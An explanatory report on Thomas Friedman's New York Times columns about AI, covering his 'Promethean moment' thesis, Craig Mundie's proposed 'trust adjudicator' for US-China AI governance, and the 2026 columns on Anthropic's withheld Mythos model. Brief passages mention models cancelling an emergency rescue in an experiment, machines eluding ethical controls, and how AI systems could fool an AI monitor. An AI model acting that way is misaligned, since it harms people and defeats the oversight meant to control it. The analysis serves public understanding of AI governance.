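# Thomas Friedman's New York Times columns on artificial intelligence

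## Friedman's first argument: AI as a "Promethean moment"

Thomas L. Friedman is an American journalist who writes the foreign affairs column in the New York Times. Since March 2023 he has argued there that artificial intelligence (AI) will change every part of life at once. He later added that the United States and China must build shared safeguards into it even while they compete. He calls the arrival of AI a "Promethean moment", after the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire from the gods and gave it to people.

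Friedman took over the column in January 1995, according to the *Thomas L. Friedman Official Biography*, after years of reporting from Beirut, Jerusalem and Washington. He has won three Pulitzer Prizes and written seven books, several of them about globalization and technology. *The World Is Flat* (2005) sold more than four million copies. Much of his writing about AI continues the argument of *Thank You for Being Late* (2016), in which he argued that three forces, "the market, Mother Nature and Moore's Law", were speeding up together and reshaping politics, work and ethics. Moore's law is the 1965 projection by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling.

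Friedman's main guide to the technology is Craig Mundie, one of several experts he calls his tutors. Mundie spent 22 years at Microsoft, rising to chief research and strategy officer, and wrote *Genesis* (2024), a book on AI, with Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. He still advises Microsoft and co-chairs an unofficial dialogue with China on AI, according to Planet Word's *Craig Mundie*, a profile from the language museum that Friedman's wife founded. COSM's *Craig Mundie*, an undated conference biography, lists OpenAI among the organizations he advises, and Hachette Book Group's *Craig Mundie* describes him as an investor or adviser in young companies working on AI and other fields. Friedman told readers in 2023 that Mundie sat on the museum's board and had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, and in 2024 that he still advised Microsoft. In those columns, Friedman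 did not mention any role for Mundie as an adviser to OpenAI or as an investor or adviser in young companies. The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell has since objected to claims that Friedman took from Mundie, according to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people and, in Friedman's usage, can improve itself. Agentic AI uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions.

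### The March 2023 column

*I just saw AI magic, and it's the future* (Friedman, 2023) opens with a demonstration of GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. (The title is from the Minnesota Star Tribune's reprint; the Times headline was "Our New Promethean Moment".) Mundie was preparing to brief the museum's board about the model. He asked it to summarize Planet Word and its mission in 400 words, then in 200, then in Arabic, in Mandarin, and as a Shakespearean sonnet in English. Finally, he asked for an abecedarian, a poem whose lines begin with successive letters of the alphabet. Each version took seconds. Friedman "could barely sleep that night", and thought of the tornado that carries Dorothy out of Kansas in *The Wizard of Oz*.

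The demonstration is thin evidence for a turning point in history. Mundie had told Friedman beforehand that he was about to see mankind's greatest invention to date, and Mundie chose the tasks. All six were restatements of one short text, and nobody in the column checks the Arabic or the Mandarin. In *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, a reply from later that month, the climate writer Bill McKibben called the poetry mediocre and guessed that the Mandarin was too. But the demonstration did show one program following plain instructions to do six different jobs that nobody had programmed it to do, which earlier software could not do. Friedman was right to notice that generality, and he needs it for the next step of his argument.

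Friedman defines a Promethean moment as one when new tools, ways of thinking or energy sources are so far ahead of the old ones that "you can't just change one thing, you have to change everything". "Everything" covers how people create, compete, collaborate, work, learn, govern, cheat, commit crimes and fight wars. He counts five earlier cases in the last 600 years: the printing press, the scientific revolution, the agricultural and industrial revolutions combined, nuclear power, and personal computing with the internet.

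That list is his only support for treating such moments as a class, and it's an odd one. It includes both a machine and an intellectual movement that lasted well over a century. Nuclear power hardly fits the definition, because it transformed war and diplomacy while most people went on working, learning and trading much as before. The printing press fits well, but the changes it brought took generations, and the definition doesn't specify how long "everything" may take to change.

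Friedman says the present moment is different because no single invention drives it. He describes a loop in which machines sense, digitize, process, learn, share and act, with AI helping at more and more steps and manufacturers putting the loop into cars, fridges, phones and fighter jets. He calls this a technology "supercycle". The idea makes his claim of a Promethean moment more plausible, since the steam engine also needed mines, ironworks and railways before it changed much. It also makes the claim harder to refute, because progress anywhere in the loop supports it, while a stall in chatbots would be only weak evidence against it.

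Friedman's example of AI's benefits is AlphaFold, a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, on which their function depends. Experimenters had worked out about 194,000 structures over decades. In 2022 the AlphaFold database grew to more than 200 million, though these are predictions rather than measurements. Friedman wrote that a human who did this would deserve a Nobel Prize, "Maybe two", and in October 2024 two of AlphaFold's makers shared the chemistry prize. McKibben objected to the speed. He would let ordinary science take another generation or two to work out the proteins, accepting that some people would die for lack of a drug, in order to lower the odds of human extinction. He was questioning whether the change is desirable, not Friedman's claim that it is coming.

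Friedman also describes AI as "dual use", meaning it can be a tool or a weapon, and compares it to nuclear energy. Governments developed nuclear energy and together built controls to keep it from bad actors, "not perfectly but not bad", whereas private companies are building AI for profit. He takes from Mundie the question of how to govern a world in which companies control technologies that grow more powerful every day and can be tools or weapons in every field, without losing the benefits. The contrast is fair, but ownership is only part of the difference. Inspectors can watch enrichment plants because the plants are large and the material is scarce, but anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them, so nuclear-style controls would have been hard to apply to AI even if a government had built GPT-4.

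Friedman's answer is the "complex adaptive coalition": business, government, social entrepreneurs, educators, competing superpowers and moral philosophers, working out together how to "get the best and cushion the worst of AI". No member can fix the problem alone, he argues, and traditional left-right politics cannot do it either. He leaves out who would call such a coalition together, what it could decide and whom its decisions would bind. With rival superpowers among the members, that last omission is most of the problem. (He and Mundie later tried to fill the gap with a design for a US-China trust system.)

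### The same idea, before and after

Much of this was already familiar to readers of Friedman's books. *ChatGPT Will Never Replace Thomas Friedman* (2023), a mock tribute in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, presented the column as his "signature Big Idea" applied to the era of ChatGPT. Jacobin summarized that idea as the claim that "profound, revolutionary, and vaguely defined things are occurring at an ever accelerating pace", so the old formulas must be abandoned.

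Both Friedman's diagnosis and much of his remedy are older than ChatGPT. While promoting his 2016 book at the University of Chicago, he called for a realignment of political ideology around "three nonlinear accelerations", The Chicago Maroon reported. In an impatient New Statesman review, *Gaia with an iPad?*, Biswas (2016) read the book as a restatement of the dominant doctrine of America's political center. In 2018 Friedman told a Fortune conference that the world was going through three climate changes, in the environment, in globalization and in technology, as Jenkins (2018) reported in *Thomas Friedman*. Because he has already announced a great acceleration under several names, readers learn less when he announces another. He may still be right this time, since AI may fit the claim he keeps making.

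Friedman (2023) returned to climate in his May column *We Are Opening the Lids on Two Giant Pandora's Boxes*. He argued that people were building machines that approach general intelligence and changing the climate at the same time, without knowing what either would lead to. James Manyika, who heads research at Google, told him that "the engineering is ahead of the science to some degree", meaning that even the builders don't fully understand how their models work or what they can do.

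Friedman shows in that column how each fear about AI calls for a different policy. Someone who worries most about China winning wants to speed up. Someone who wants everybody to have AI wants to publish the code, but the thought of ISIS using it makes the question one of arms control. Someone worried about discrimination and privacy wants regulation now, and someone who expects a superintelligence with its own goals wants to stop immediately. Friedman does not choose among them. He asks for careful, step-by-step regulation but puts more weight on morals, above all the golden rule, and warns against a humanity with godlike powers that has failed to "scale the Ten Commandments". He also hopes that AI will hasten fusion and better batteries and so rescue the climate. McKibben had answered that hope in March, arguing that engineers had already made sun and wind the cheapest power on earth and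 that what remained was to deploy them quickly.

In October 2024, *A Harris Presidency Is the Only Way to Stay Ahead of A.I* (Friedman, 2024) endorsed Kamala Harris for president, partly because Friedman thought AGI was "likely to emerge in the next four years" and the next president would have to assemble a global coalition to govern it. Mundie told him it would arrive in three to five years. They meant a "polymathic" AGI, one that would be better than any human at physics, medicine, Shakespeare and many other fields at once, and able to see patterns across them. That is a far higher bar than matching people at most intellectual work, and closer to what others call superintelligence.

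In the Harris column, Mundie also told Friedman that people cannot oversee such machines "because the machines will outsmart them". On this view, developers must build moral principles into the machines, and nations must first agree on which principles. Alignment is therefore a problem among people as well as between people and machines. The column argues only briefly for Harris herself, citing her law-enforcement background, her Silicon Valley connections and her work on AI as vice president. A good part of it argues against Donald Trump, who won the election the following week.

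Neither date has passed. Friedman's falls in late 2028 and Mundie's between late 2027 and late 2029. Outside forecasters give much later dates, though for a different milestone. In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050.

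Friedman's next major statement of the argument, the November 2025 column *Welcome to Our New Era. What Do We Call It?*, gives no date for polymathic AGI. It says only that Mundie and many others think its arrival is "a matter of when, not if". The column sets out to name the era and uses Mundie's coinage, the "Polycene", from the Greek for "many". It treats AI as one part of a general shift from pairs to multitudes. Chips that ran one instruction after another have given way to chips that run thousands of tasks at once, two Cold War blocs to shifting alignments, and trade between two countries to webs of suppliers. The complex adaptive coalition returns, with labor, regulators and philanthropists added and the competing superpowers and moral philosophers dropped. The frame now covers so much, from Syria's drought to the mayor of Friedman's home town, that it is hard to tell which of the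 changes depend on AI.

Friedman has not retreated from this view since. Ανέστη (2026) reported in *Τόμας Φρίντμαν στην Αθήνα* that Friedman, at the opening of the Athens Democracy Forum, called AI a "second Big Bang" that would get into everything.

### Does everything change at once?

The best evidence for Friedman's argument comes from research, and almost all of it appeared after he wrote. In March 2023, GPT-4 was rewording a museum's description of itself. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Decades of effort had lowered the known figure from 3 to about 2.37, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2". In theoretical physics, Chandra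 and colleagues (October 2026), in "TheoPhysEval", gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, and it got the right final answer on 49. General-purpose models have also moved into protein research, AlphaFold's field. OpenAI (November 2026), in "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities", reported laboratory evidence that proteins based on its model's designs bind to five different targets, though specialized models helped supply sequences and pick candidates.

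Mathematics comes closest to what Friedman described, because AI has changed more than one thing about the profession and mathematicians now have to ask what their work is for. About half of new papers disclose a contribution from AI, and mathematicians are fighting over who may claim credit, according to "What does authorship mean in the age of AI?" (Quanta Magazine, November 2026). In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that the companies' race to solve them harms the real goal, which is understanding.

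Most workplaces are far from this. A quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). Gallup's "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's survey "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. The economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large" in "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026).

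Friedman's claim that more people than ever had access to cheap, powerful tools has held up better. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI's "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026) put the number at 1.2 billion.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers a theory that would explain this pattern. They wrote it to challenge the wider belief that AI is a separate species of thing, on its way to superintelligence, not to reply to Friedman. They consider AI "normal" in the way that electricity is, because it may transform society, but over decades and with people in control. They distinguish the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organizations. Adoption is slow because firms must reorganize, staff must learn, laws must adapt, and users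 in fields where errors kill wait for proof of safety. They give the example of factory owners who merely swapped a steam engine for an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, once owners had rebuilt the factory floor around electricity.

The business figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The results in mathematics support it less, at least if one expected invention to be gradual too. But the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakest in mathematics, because a proof needs no customers, regulator or new factory floor. Fast change there is therefore weak evidence of how soon it will reach hospitals or insurance offices.

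Friedman would presumably accept electricity as a Promethean case, and Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that it eventually changed nearly everything. The dispute is over "at once". The 2023 column can't be checked on that point because Friedman gave no date by which everything should have changed and no measure of how much change would count. Adoption by a quarter of businesses after three and a half years could be the start of a rapid transformation or a sign of ordinary, gradual change. The earlier moments on his list don't help, because some of them took generations. A forecast of productivity growth by a specific year would have let readers decide. The closest he has come since is the forecast of AGI by 2028, which could come true with most offices unchanged.

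## The proposal for a shared US-China trust system

The coalition that Friedman called for in 2023 had no way to bind rival powers. He later focused on the two powers that matter most for AI, the United States and China. In September 2025 he published a plan, mostly Craig Mundie's, for rules that both countries would build into every product containing AI. He calls this system of shared rules and technical checks a "trust architecture".

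### From electric cars to AGI

Friedman spent a week in Beijing and Shanghai in late 2024 and wrote two columns about it that December. One of them, *How Elon Musk and Taylor Swift can resolve US-China relations*, is about trade and contains no proposal for governing AI. Friedman wanted the US to raise tariffs gradually, giving it time to produce more manufacturers like Musk. China would use the same time to let its people consume more, including Swift's albums. Two remarks in the column foreshadow his later argument. He warned that the world would not let China make everything and import only "soybeans and potatoes". And Eric Chen, who founded a Chinese materials company, told him that America's future competitor was probably AI rather than China, and that it was "coming for both of us".

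The progressive news site Common Dreams published a scornful reply. Its author accepted Friedman's main observation, that Chinese manufacturing had leapt ahead, but rejected his explanation. Friedman had quoted an American consultant who said that Trump's first-term tariffs were China's "Sputnik moment". The reply countered that China had been rising for 40 years without Trump's help. It also accused Friedman of treating low consumption as an illness, and doubted that he had ever gone to a concert in Shanghai. (The antiwar group CODEPINK attacked the column in nearly the same words, so the two amount to one criticism.)

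The reply's points about reporting and culture don't bear on AI. Its complaint about narrow reporting has some force, because most of the people Friedman names are executives, consultants, officials or fellow journalists, and some of his details about robots come from Chinese state media. The reply is weaker on culture, because riverside karaoke doesn't answer his point that a young Chinese person can be imprisoned for a song lyric.

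The AI proposal first appears in the other December column. In *What I learned most from my trip to China* (2024), Friedman called for a new Shanghai Communiqué, modeled on the 1972 document that set terms for normal relations between the two countries. Both would embed algorithms in all AI systems to stop bad actors from using them for destruction and to stop the systems from destroying their makers. The rest of the world would have to follow. Friedman cited as a precedent a statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. US officials told him that its 17 words took months to negotiate. He meant this as encouragement, but it also shows how much was left to negotiate, since the statement covers a single decision and he wanted rules for every AI system.

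By March 2025, Friedman was urging Trump and Xi to meet "like, tomorrow" about AGI and leave tariffs, trade and Taiwan for later. In a column from Beijing, reprinted by the Oman Observer as *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI* (2025), he argued that US-Chinese collaboration on AI would do for stability what Soviet-American arms control had done since the 1970s. Without common standards, he wrote, the two countries would face "the TikTok problem on steroids" and end up trading only soybeans for soy sauce. He attributed this limited trade to mutual suspicion, whereas in December he had argued that China's industrial strength left America little but soybeans to sell.

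Friedman also quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told a forum in Beijing that people should build more trust among themselves before they develop superintelligent machines. Friedman took this as support for his proposal, though he hoped that rules inside the technology would help to produce the trust that Harari wanted to come first.

### The argument of September 2025

*The one danger that should unite the US and China* makes Friedman's full case. It begins by claiming that AI will spread like vapor into every product, from toasters to pacemakers. His own reporting supports this, at least for China. In *I Just Saw the Future. It Was Not in America* (2025), a young car engineer told him that Chinese manufacturers now brag about how much AI they insert, and that bosses demand it even on a simple refrigerator line. Some of them don't yet know what they will use it for. This shows that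 manufacturers are enthusiastic about AI, not that they find it useful, but enthusiasm is enough for Friedman's argument because even a refrigerator with pointless AI in it can send data to its maker.

Friedman argues that these products will come to resemble TikTok because they will stay connected and collect data. In 2020 Trump demanded that TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or face a ban, because it captured users' locations and browsing histories, which Beijing might exploit. Friedman expects jet engines, power grids and artificial hips to raise the same suspicion. He predicts that Americans and Chinese will then refuse each other's goods if they contain AI, reducing trade between the two countries to soybeans and soy sauce.

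TikTok itself suggests a milder outcome. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes a deal to transfer the app to US control, which China had previously ruled out. Governments have alternatives to banning a product. They can change who owns it, dictate where it stores its data, or allow it in homes but not in power stations. Mundie told Starling Insights, which publishes on risk and company culture, that countries are on a path to autarky if banning is their only way to deal with things they don't trust. Friedman had put trade between the two countries at almost $600 billion a year, and a good part of that would probably survive even strong suspicion about software.

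The next premise concerns who or what does the harm. In 2023 Friedman had called AI dual-use. He now calls it the first "quadruple-use" technology, because a person can order a robot to mow the lawn or to tear up the neighbor's, and the robot may before long be able to choose either by itself. If so, laws that only deter people would miss half the problem. (His evidence that machines might choose badly includes an experiment in which models cancelled an emergency rescue.)

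Friedman then argues that nuclear deterrence won't work for AI. A few states owned the bombs and could bargain over them, but anyone can get AI through private companies' open-source releases. He asks readers to imagine that everyone owns a "nuclear bazooka" that keeps improving and may fire itself. The comparison overstates what most people can do with a chatbot, but the reasoning holds, because deterrence requires identifying and threatening the attacker, and a criminal with a downloaded model is hard to identify.

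Friedman concludes that the two powers must practice "co-opetition", competing for the best AI while cooperating on one mechanism to prevent the worst outcomes, such as systems going rogue. He writes that "They will have no choice", but this doesn't follow from his premises. Both countries might be better off with an agreement and still fail to reach one, because each would gain most if only the other held back. Friedman partly concedes this when he writes that neither will be eager to accept limits that could slow its AI industry.

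### Mundie's design

Mundie starts from the principle that only AI can regulate AI, because human institutions are too slow to do so. Friedman compares governing a fleet of autonomous drones with 20th-century institutions to asking a dog to regulate the New York Stock Exchange. In an interview with Thoman in *AI Will Transform the World*, Mundie gave another reason: every society has its own rules, and he thinks AI is better than people at reconciling them. He also said that society should not leave the rules to the developers of each system.

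The design centers on the "trust adjudicator", a component inside every AI-enabled system. It approves or blocks each action before the system carries it out, whether a person or the machine began it. MacFie's mailing-list post *Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance* gives a more technical description, quoting a speaker who is probably Mundie. The adjudicator is "a wrapper around an existing AI" that receives the AI's inputs and attempted outputs and signs the outputs it permits. The rules come from a "giant curated wiki", where each country fills in its own page without negotiating with anyone. An AI operating in a country's "virtual sovereign environment" applies that country's page.

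The adjudicator applies written law first. Every major economy forbids theft, murder and fraud, and Friedman stresses that neither country would have to adopt the other's laws. Where no written law applies, the adjudicator turns to "doxa", a Greek word for common belief, which Friedman uses to mean principles such as honesty, fairness, respect for human life and the golden rule.

Mundie had worked on these layers for some time. In *Genesis*, he and his co-authors had already asked whose cultural and moral values should guide machines, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. At Oxford in January 2025, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield asked how a machine could follow human values without the senses and instincts people use to grasp them, and Mundie offered doxa as an answer. Lang, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, summarizes Mundie's doxa as the fundamental and "ineffable"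 presuppositions that societies rely on to function. In June, the summary of *An Interview with Craig Mundie* (2025) also listed natural law, between written law and doxa, but Friedman's September column leaves it out.

Three working groups would build the system, an approach modeled on US-Soviet arms control. The first would apply the trust evaluation across different models and platforms, the second would draft laws for adopting the system, and the third, a diplomatic group, would bring in other countries and protect members from countries that refuse. Countries that want to trade with the US and China, or connect to their AI systems, would have to comply.

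This threat gives other countries a reason to join, which the 2023 coalition did not offer. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes two main proposals from the AI safety community: throttling Chinese AI development or making a deal with China. Friedman and Mundie want a deal with China and throttling for any country that stays outside it. The threat would work only while both powers enforced it, since either could profit by selling to countries that the other had shut out.

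Friedman reports one experiment in support of the design. Around March 2025, Mundie's group trained a large language model on 200 fables from two countries to give it "rudimentary moral and ethical reasoning", as one might teach a young child. Mundie said the experiment was small but "showed promise". Friedman doesn't name the countries or the model. He also doesn't say how Mundie's group tested it, what they compared it with or how it scored, so readers can't tell what Mundie found promising. A proper test would give the model new dilemmas and compare its answers with those it gave before it was trained on the fables.

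Tests on fables are also easy to misread. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark for matching fables with their morals, found that the largest models were accurate overall but inconsistent when the form of the questions changed. Altered versions of the stories showed that the models relied partly on memorized text and on the position of the answers, so a model can evidently identify the moral of one of Aesop's fables without being able to apply it.

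Friedman and Mundie presented their framework at Stanford in January 2026. It is now part of a research initiative across several Stanford departments, according to the Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026). Pentland writes in *Trusted AI* (2026) that faculty from Stanford, Berkeley and MIT are working out the details of a recent US-China agreement on trustworthy AI agents.

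### A hip implant under two legal systems

Friedman's opening example is a Chinese-made "smart hip" that learns from its wearer's movements. He would refuse one unless the United States and China had agreed on a common ethical architecture, but he doesn't show what that architecture would do. The example below was written for this report, and its laws are hypothetical.

A company in country A makes the implant, and a patient in country B wears it. Police in A ask the company where the patient is. A's law requires the company to answer, but B's law forbids sending a patient's health data abroad without consent. The company passes the request to the implant, and the implant's AI prepares a message containing the location. The adjudicator intercepts the message. Because the implant is operating in B, the adjudicator checks B's page, finds the prohibition and does not sign the message. The implant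 therefore doesn't send it, but continues to adjust the patient's stride.

So far the design does what Friedman wants for the patient. But the company has broken the law in A, so A's government can fine it or order it to change the implant's software. The adjudicator has decided what the device does, but the dispute between the two countries remains unresolved.

The result also depends on where the AI is. Suppose the implant sends its readings to a server in A, which calculates the adjustments. The patient's location is then already in A when the police ask for it, and someone has to decide whether the AI is operating where the server is or where the patient is. Friedman would apply the host country's rules, regardless of where the developer built or runs the AI, which presumably means B's rules. A would have to accept that foreign law governs a computer on its own soil. If the patient flies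 to A on holiday, the adjudicator will apply A's rules and sign the message that it blocked the day before.

If neither country has a law on the subject, the adjudicator turns to doxa. The request might come from a woman who says that the patient is her father, has dementia and hasn't come home. Respect for human life favors sending the location, and so does the golden rule, since most people would want someone to find them. But a violent former partner could tell the same story, and then respect for life favors withholding it. The same principles apply in both cases, but the adjudicator lacks the facts and a rule for what to do when it can't establish them.

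### Objections to the design

Other researchers have also considered whose law applies. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) considers databases of each jurisdiction's law, similar to Mundie's wiki, that an AI could consult as it works. It leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users have the authority to choose the jurisdiction. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains why looking up rules isn't enough. A system must also interpret facts such as where a person habitually lives or where the damage occurred, and the law normally leaves judges some discretion over these. Mundie's adjudicator would have to make such judgments instantly, and Friedman mentions no court that could hear an appeal.

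A harder problem arises when the host country's law is itself harmful. Werbach notes that China has used AI to enforce its policies toward the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang. If Chinese law authorizes a surveillance system, an adjudicator that checks written law first will approve it. Friedman writes that every action must pass a "universal threshold for safety, ethics and human well-being", but he applies doxa only where no written law covers the action, so doxa could not overrule a bad law. The two governments would probably accept only an adjudicator that defers to their laws, but such an adjudicator offers little to people who fear what governments do with AI.

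Doxa, by contrast, may forbid too much. *Legal Alignment* accepts that law will sometimes be an incomplete guide, so some second layer is necessary. But legislators often leave things unregulated on purpose. Most lies are legal, including those people tell to hide a surprise party, bluff at poker or protect a patient's privacy from a nosy caller. An adjudicator that required honesty wherever no law applied would ban things that free societies deliberately permit. Friedman's own example, the story of George Washington confessing about the cherry tree, teaches a child that lying is wrong, but not when it is kind or what to do when honesty would get someone hurt.

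The adjudicator would monitor everything a device does and could block any of it, which would make it well suited to spying and sabotage. Before putting it into power stations and pacemakers, each government would want to inspect the code, the trained model, the key that signs approvals and the channel that delivers updates. It would also want proof that the device on sale runs the version its experts inspected. A signature can show that the adjudicator approved an output, but not that the approval was sensible or that the device has no other way to send data.

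Research from 2025 and 2026 on verifying international AI agreements offers the proposal limited help, because much of it concerns large data centers and their specialized chips, which inspectors can hope to find and count. Even in data centers, each country has to prove what its computers are doing without revealing its secrets. Billions of toasters, cars and implants would be far harder to check. The shared system may not be able to cover military AI at all. Werbach doubts that either country will give up using AI for cyberattacks or for recruiting spies.

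Using AI to supervise AI is less circular than it sounds. Developers already put separate filters around their chatbots, and checking one action against a rule can be easier than running the whole system safely. But the adjudicator could make mistakes, and people or other AI systems could learn to fool it. It could also miss a harmful plan whose individual steps look innocent.

The proposal's biggest gap is openly downloadable models, because anyone who has the files can run the model without the wrapper. Werbach reports that leading Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek release their best models this way, while American ones release less powerful models. According to Lang, Mundie acknowledged at Oxford that open-source AI would need policing through technical controls. For Werbach, it is still an open research question whether kill switches are possible, or digital fingerprints that reveal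 which model an attacker used.

Friedman wants the adjudicator both to make Chinese and American products trustworthy to each other's customers and to stop "super-empowered" thieves, hackers and terrorists. It is much better suited to the first job. A company that wants to sell artificial hips in America has a reason to install an approved component, and customs officers can turn back hips without one, but a terrorist with a downloaded model has no reason to install the component.

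Friedman writes that the system "may be impossible" because the machines may already be able to elude ethical controls and Americans may be too divided from one another and from the world to build shared trust. He thinks they have to try anyway, and he invites better ideas. Mundie told Thoman that there is currently no solution to "the trust question".

Singer (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers a grand bargain on AI neither realistic nor desirable. He recommends talks confined to the most extreme risks, which both governments have begun to take seriously. Such talks would not help the trade in artificial hips, but they would require much less of the two governments. On Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant in a long-running unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security said that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, because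 the two governments do not trust each other.

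## The 2026 columns and the Trump-Xi summits

The September 2025 plan covered every product with AI in it. In 2026 Friedman concentrated on the danger of small groups using AI to break into software that the United States and China both depend on. By May he wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to address this danger first, and Mundie would have accepted cooperation "only on this narrow issue".

### A model held back

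On April 7, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but only to about 40 companies. They included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors. Friedman (2026), in *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*, set aside the war with Iran to write about it. He wondered whether history would remember the day for the model or for the bombing of Iran that the US had postponed. (The title is from the Australian site The Nightly; the Times headline was "Anthropic's Restraint Is a Terrifying Warning Sign".)

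The newsletter NextDraft, in *Restraint Constraint*, quotes Friedman's central argument that the model wrote software better than any other then available, and that the same skill made it better at finding flaws in nearly all of the world's popular programs. A company can use such a model to repair its own products, but Friedman thought that criminals could use it to hack almost every major software system, including those of the 40 companies.

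Friedman treats Anthropic's restraint as evidence that its model is dangerous. Because the company gave up sales, its restraint is better evidence than an advertisement would be, but announcing that a product is too powerful to sell also attracts attention. Friedman denied that the announcement was a publicity stunt and reported that technology companies had talked privately with Trump's officials about what the model meant for national security. Those talks suggest that the companies took the threat seriously, though Anthropic could still profit from a warning it believed.

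Friedman's argument depends less on how dangerous Mythos was than on how soon others would match it. The technology journalist Casey Newton, whom NextDraft also quotes, thought it might be soon, because the model's hacking ability had come from general improvements that every leading laboratory was pursuing rather than from special training in cyberattacks. If he was right, Anthropic's restraint allowed time for repairs but could only briefly delay others from gaining the same ability.

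In the column, Mundie proposed, among other remedies, protected spaces inside public and private networks where trusted companies and governments could move their most important services. The US would build these spaces with China and other responsible countries, but *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, noted that Washington was restricting chip exports to China that same week.

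### The common foe

A week before Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing, Friedman argued for joint action in *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (The New York Times, 2026). He compared the meeting to Richard Nixon's 1972 visit to Mao Zedong, when shared fear of the Soviet Union brought two hostile governments into a tacit alliance. This time, Mundie told him, the common problem was a technology rather than a country. With the latest models, "two guys in a cave" with a laptop and a satellite connection could attack any society's critical infrastructure.

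The argument depends on a change in deterrence. For years, Mundie said, the US and China had probed each other's networks and planted malware in them. Each had reason to go no further because the other could retaliate in kind. If China turned off the lights in Washington, the US could turn them off in Beijing. Mundie likened this to the mutually assured destruction of the nuclear age. But a small group has no power grid to lose, so the threat of retaliation doesn't restrain it.

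Deterrence between the two governments survives this, since Beijing can still expect the United States to retaliate if China attacks it. But the new attackers could weaken deterrence in a way Friedman doesn't mention. If a city loses power and nobody can tell whether a gang or a government did it, the victim might retaliate against the wrong country. That danger gives both governments a reason to talk quickly, even if they distrust each other.

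The comparison with 1972 makes agreement look easier than it is. Neither Washington nor Beijing had created the Soviet Union, their common enemy then, but companies in both countries are building the AI that takes its place in the comparison. Each government also wants its own spies to have the abilities that make AI dangerous. For example, a model that finds flaws in widely used software threatens Americans if criminals have it, but it can also help American intelligence agencies.

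The comparison is apt in another respect. Nixon and Mao cooperated because they feared the same thing, even though they did not trust each other or share a moral code. This suggests that Friedman had asked for too much in 2025, when he called for a trust adjudicator and shared moral principles. In May he left out both. Mundie now wanted the two countries to control who gets the most capable models and to build defenses in case those models leak.

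Friedman called on the "G2", the US and China, to work with what he called the "I7": Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance. He had first described his coalition in 2023 without naming any members. The companies belong in it because they make the models and decide who gets them. But limits on distribution would affect the seven unevenly, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already restricting access to their newest models, while DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories usually publish theirs. The list also leaves out Elon Musk's AI company and several Chinese developers, and if an outsider published even one capable model, it could undo the restraint of all seven.

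When Trump was reportedly considering government oversight of AI models before their release, Friedman wrote, "That is very wise of Trump." That summer the administration restricted the release of Anthropic's Fable model but quickly lifted the restrictions, according to Prescott's (2026) Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*.

### Whether there is a deal to make

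Those who put American advantage first doubt that Beijing would keep an agreement and see no reliable way to catch it cheating. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show what a data center is computing. An agreement might then constrain the US more than China, because employees and reporters in the US expose violations.

On this view, the lead also makes Americans safer. Because an American company built Mythos first, the company could choose who received it, and American firms could start repairing their software before rivals had a comparable tool. Telling China what the model had found would have revealed which American systems to attack. And if AI starts to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could close it.

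The Asia Society disputes the idea of such a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. It argues that the race has no finish line because competitors would copy even AGI, just as the Soviet Union ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. It also puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months, and notes that the gap shrank while Washington was tightening export controls on chips.

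That is awkward for anyone who relies on export controls, though it doesn't prove the controls failed, since China might have caught up completely without them. A small gap doesn't make a deal easier either. A country that is two months behind may prefer to catch up before it accepts limits, and its rival can't slow down for long without losing the lead.

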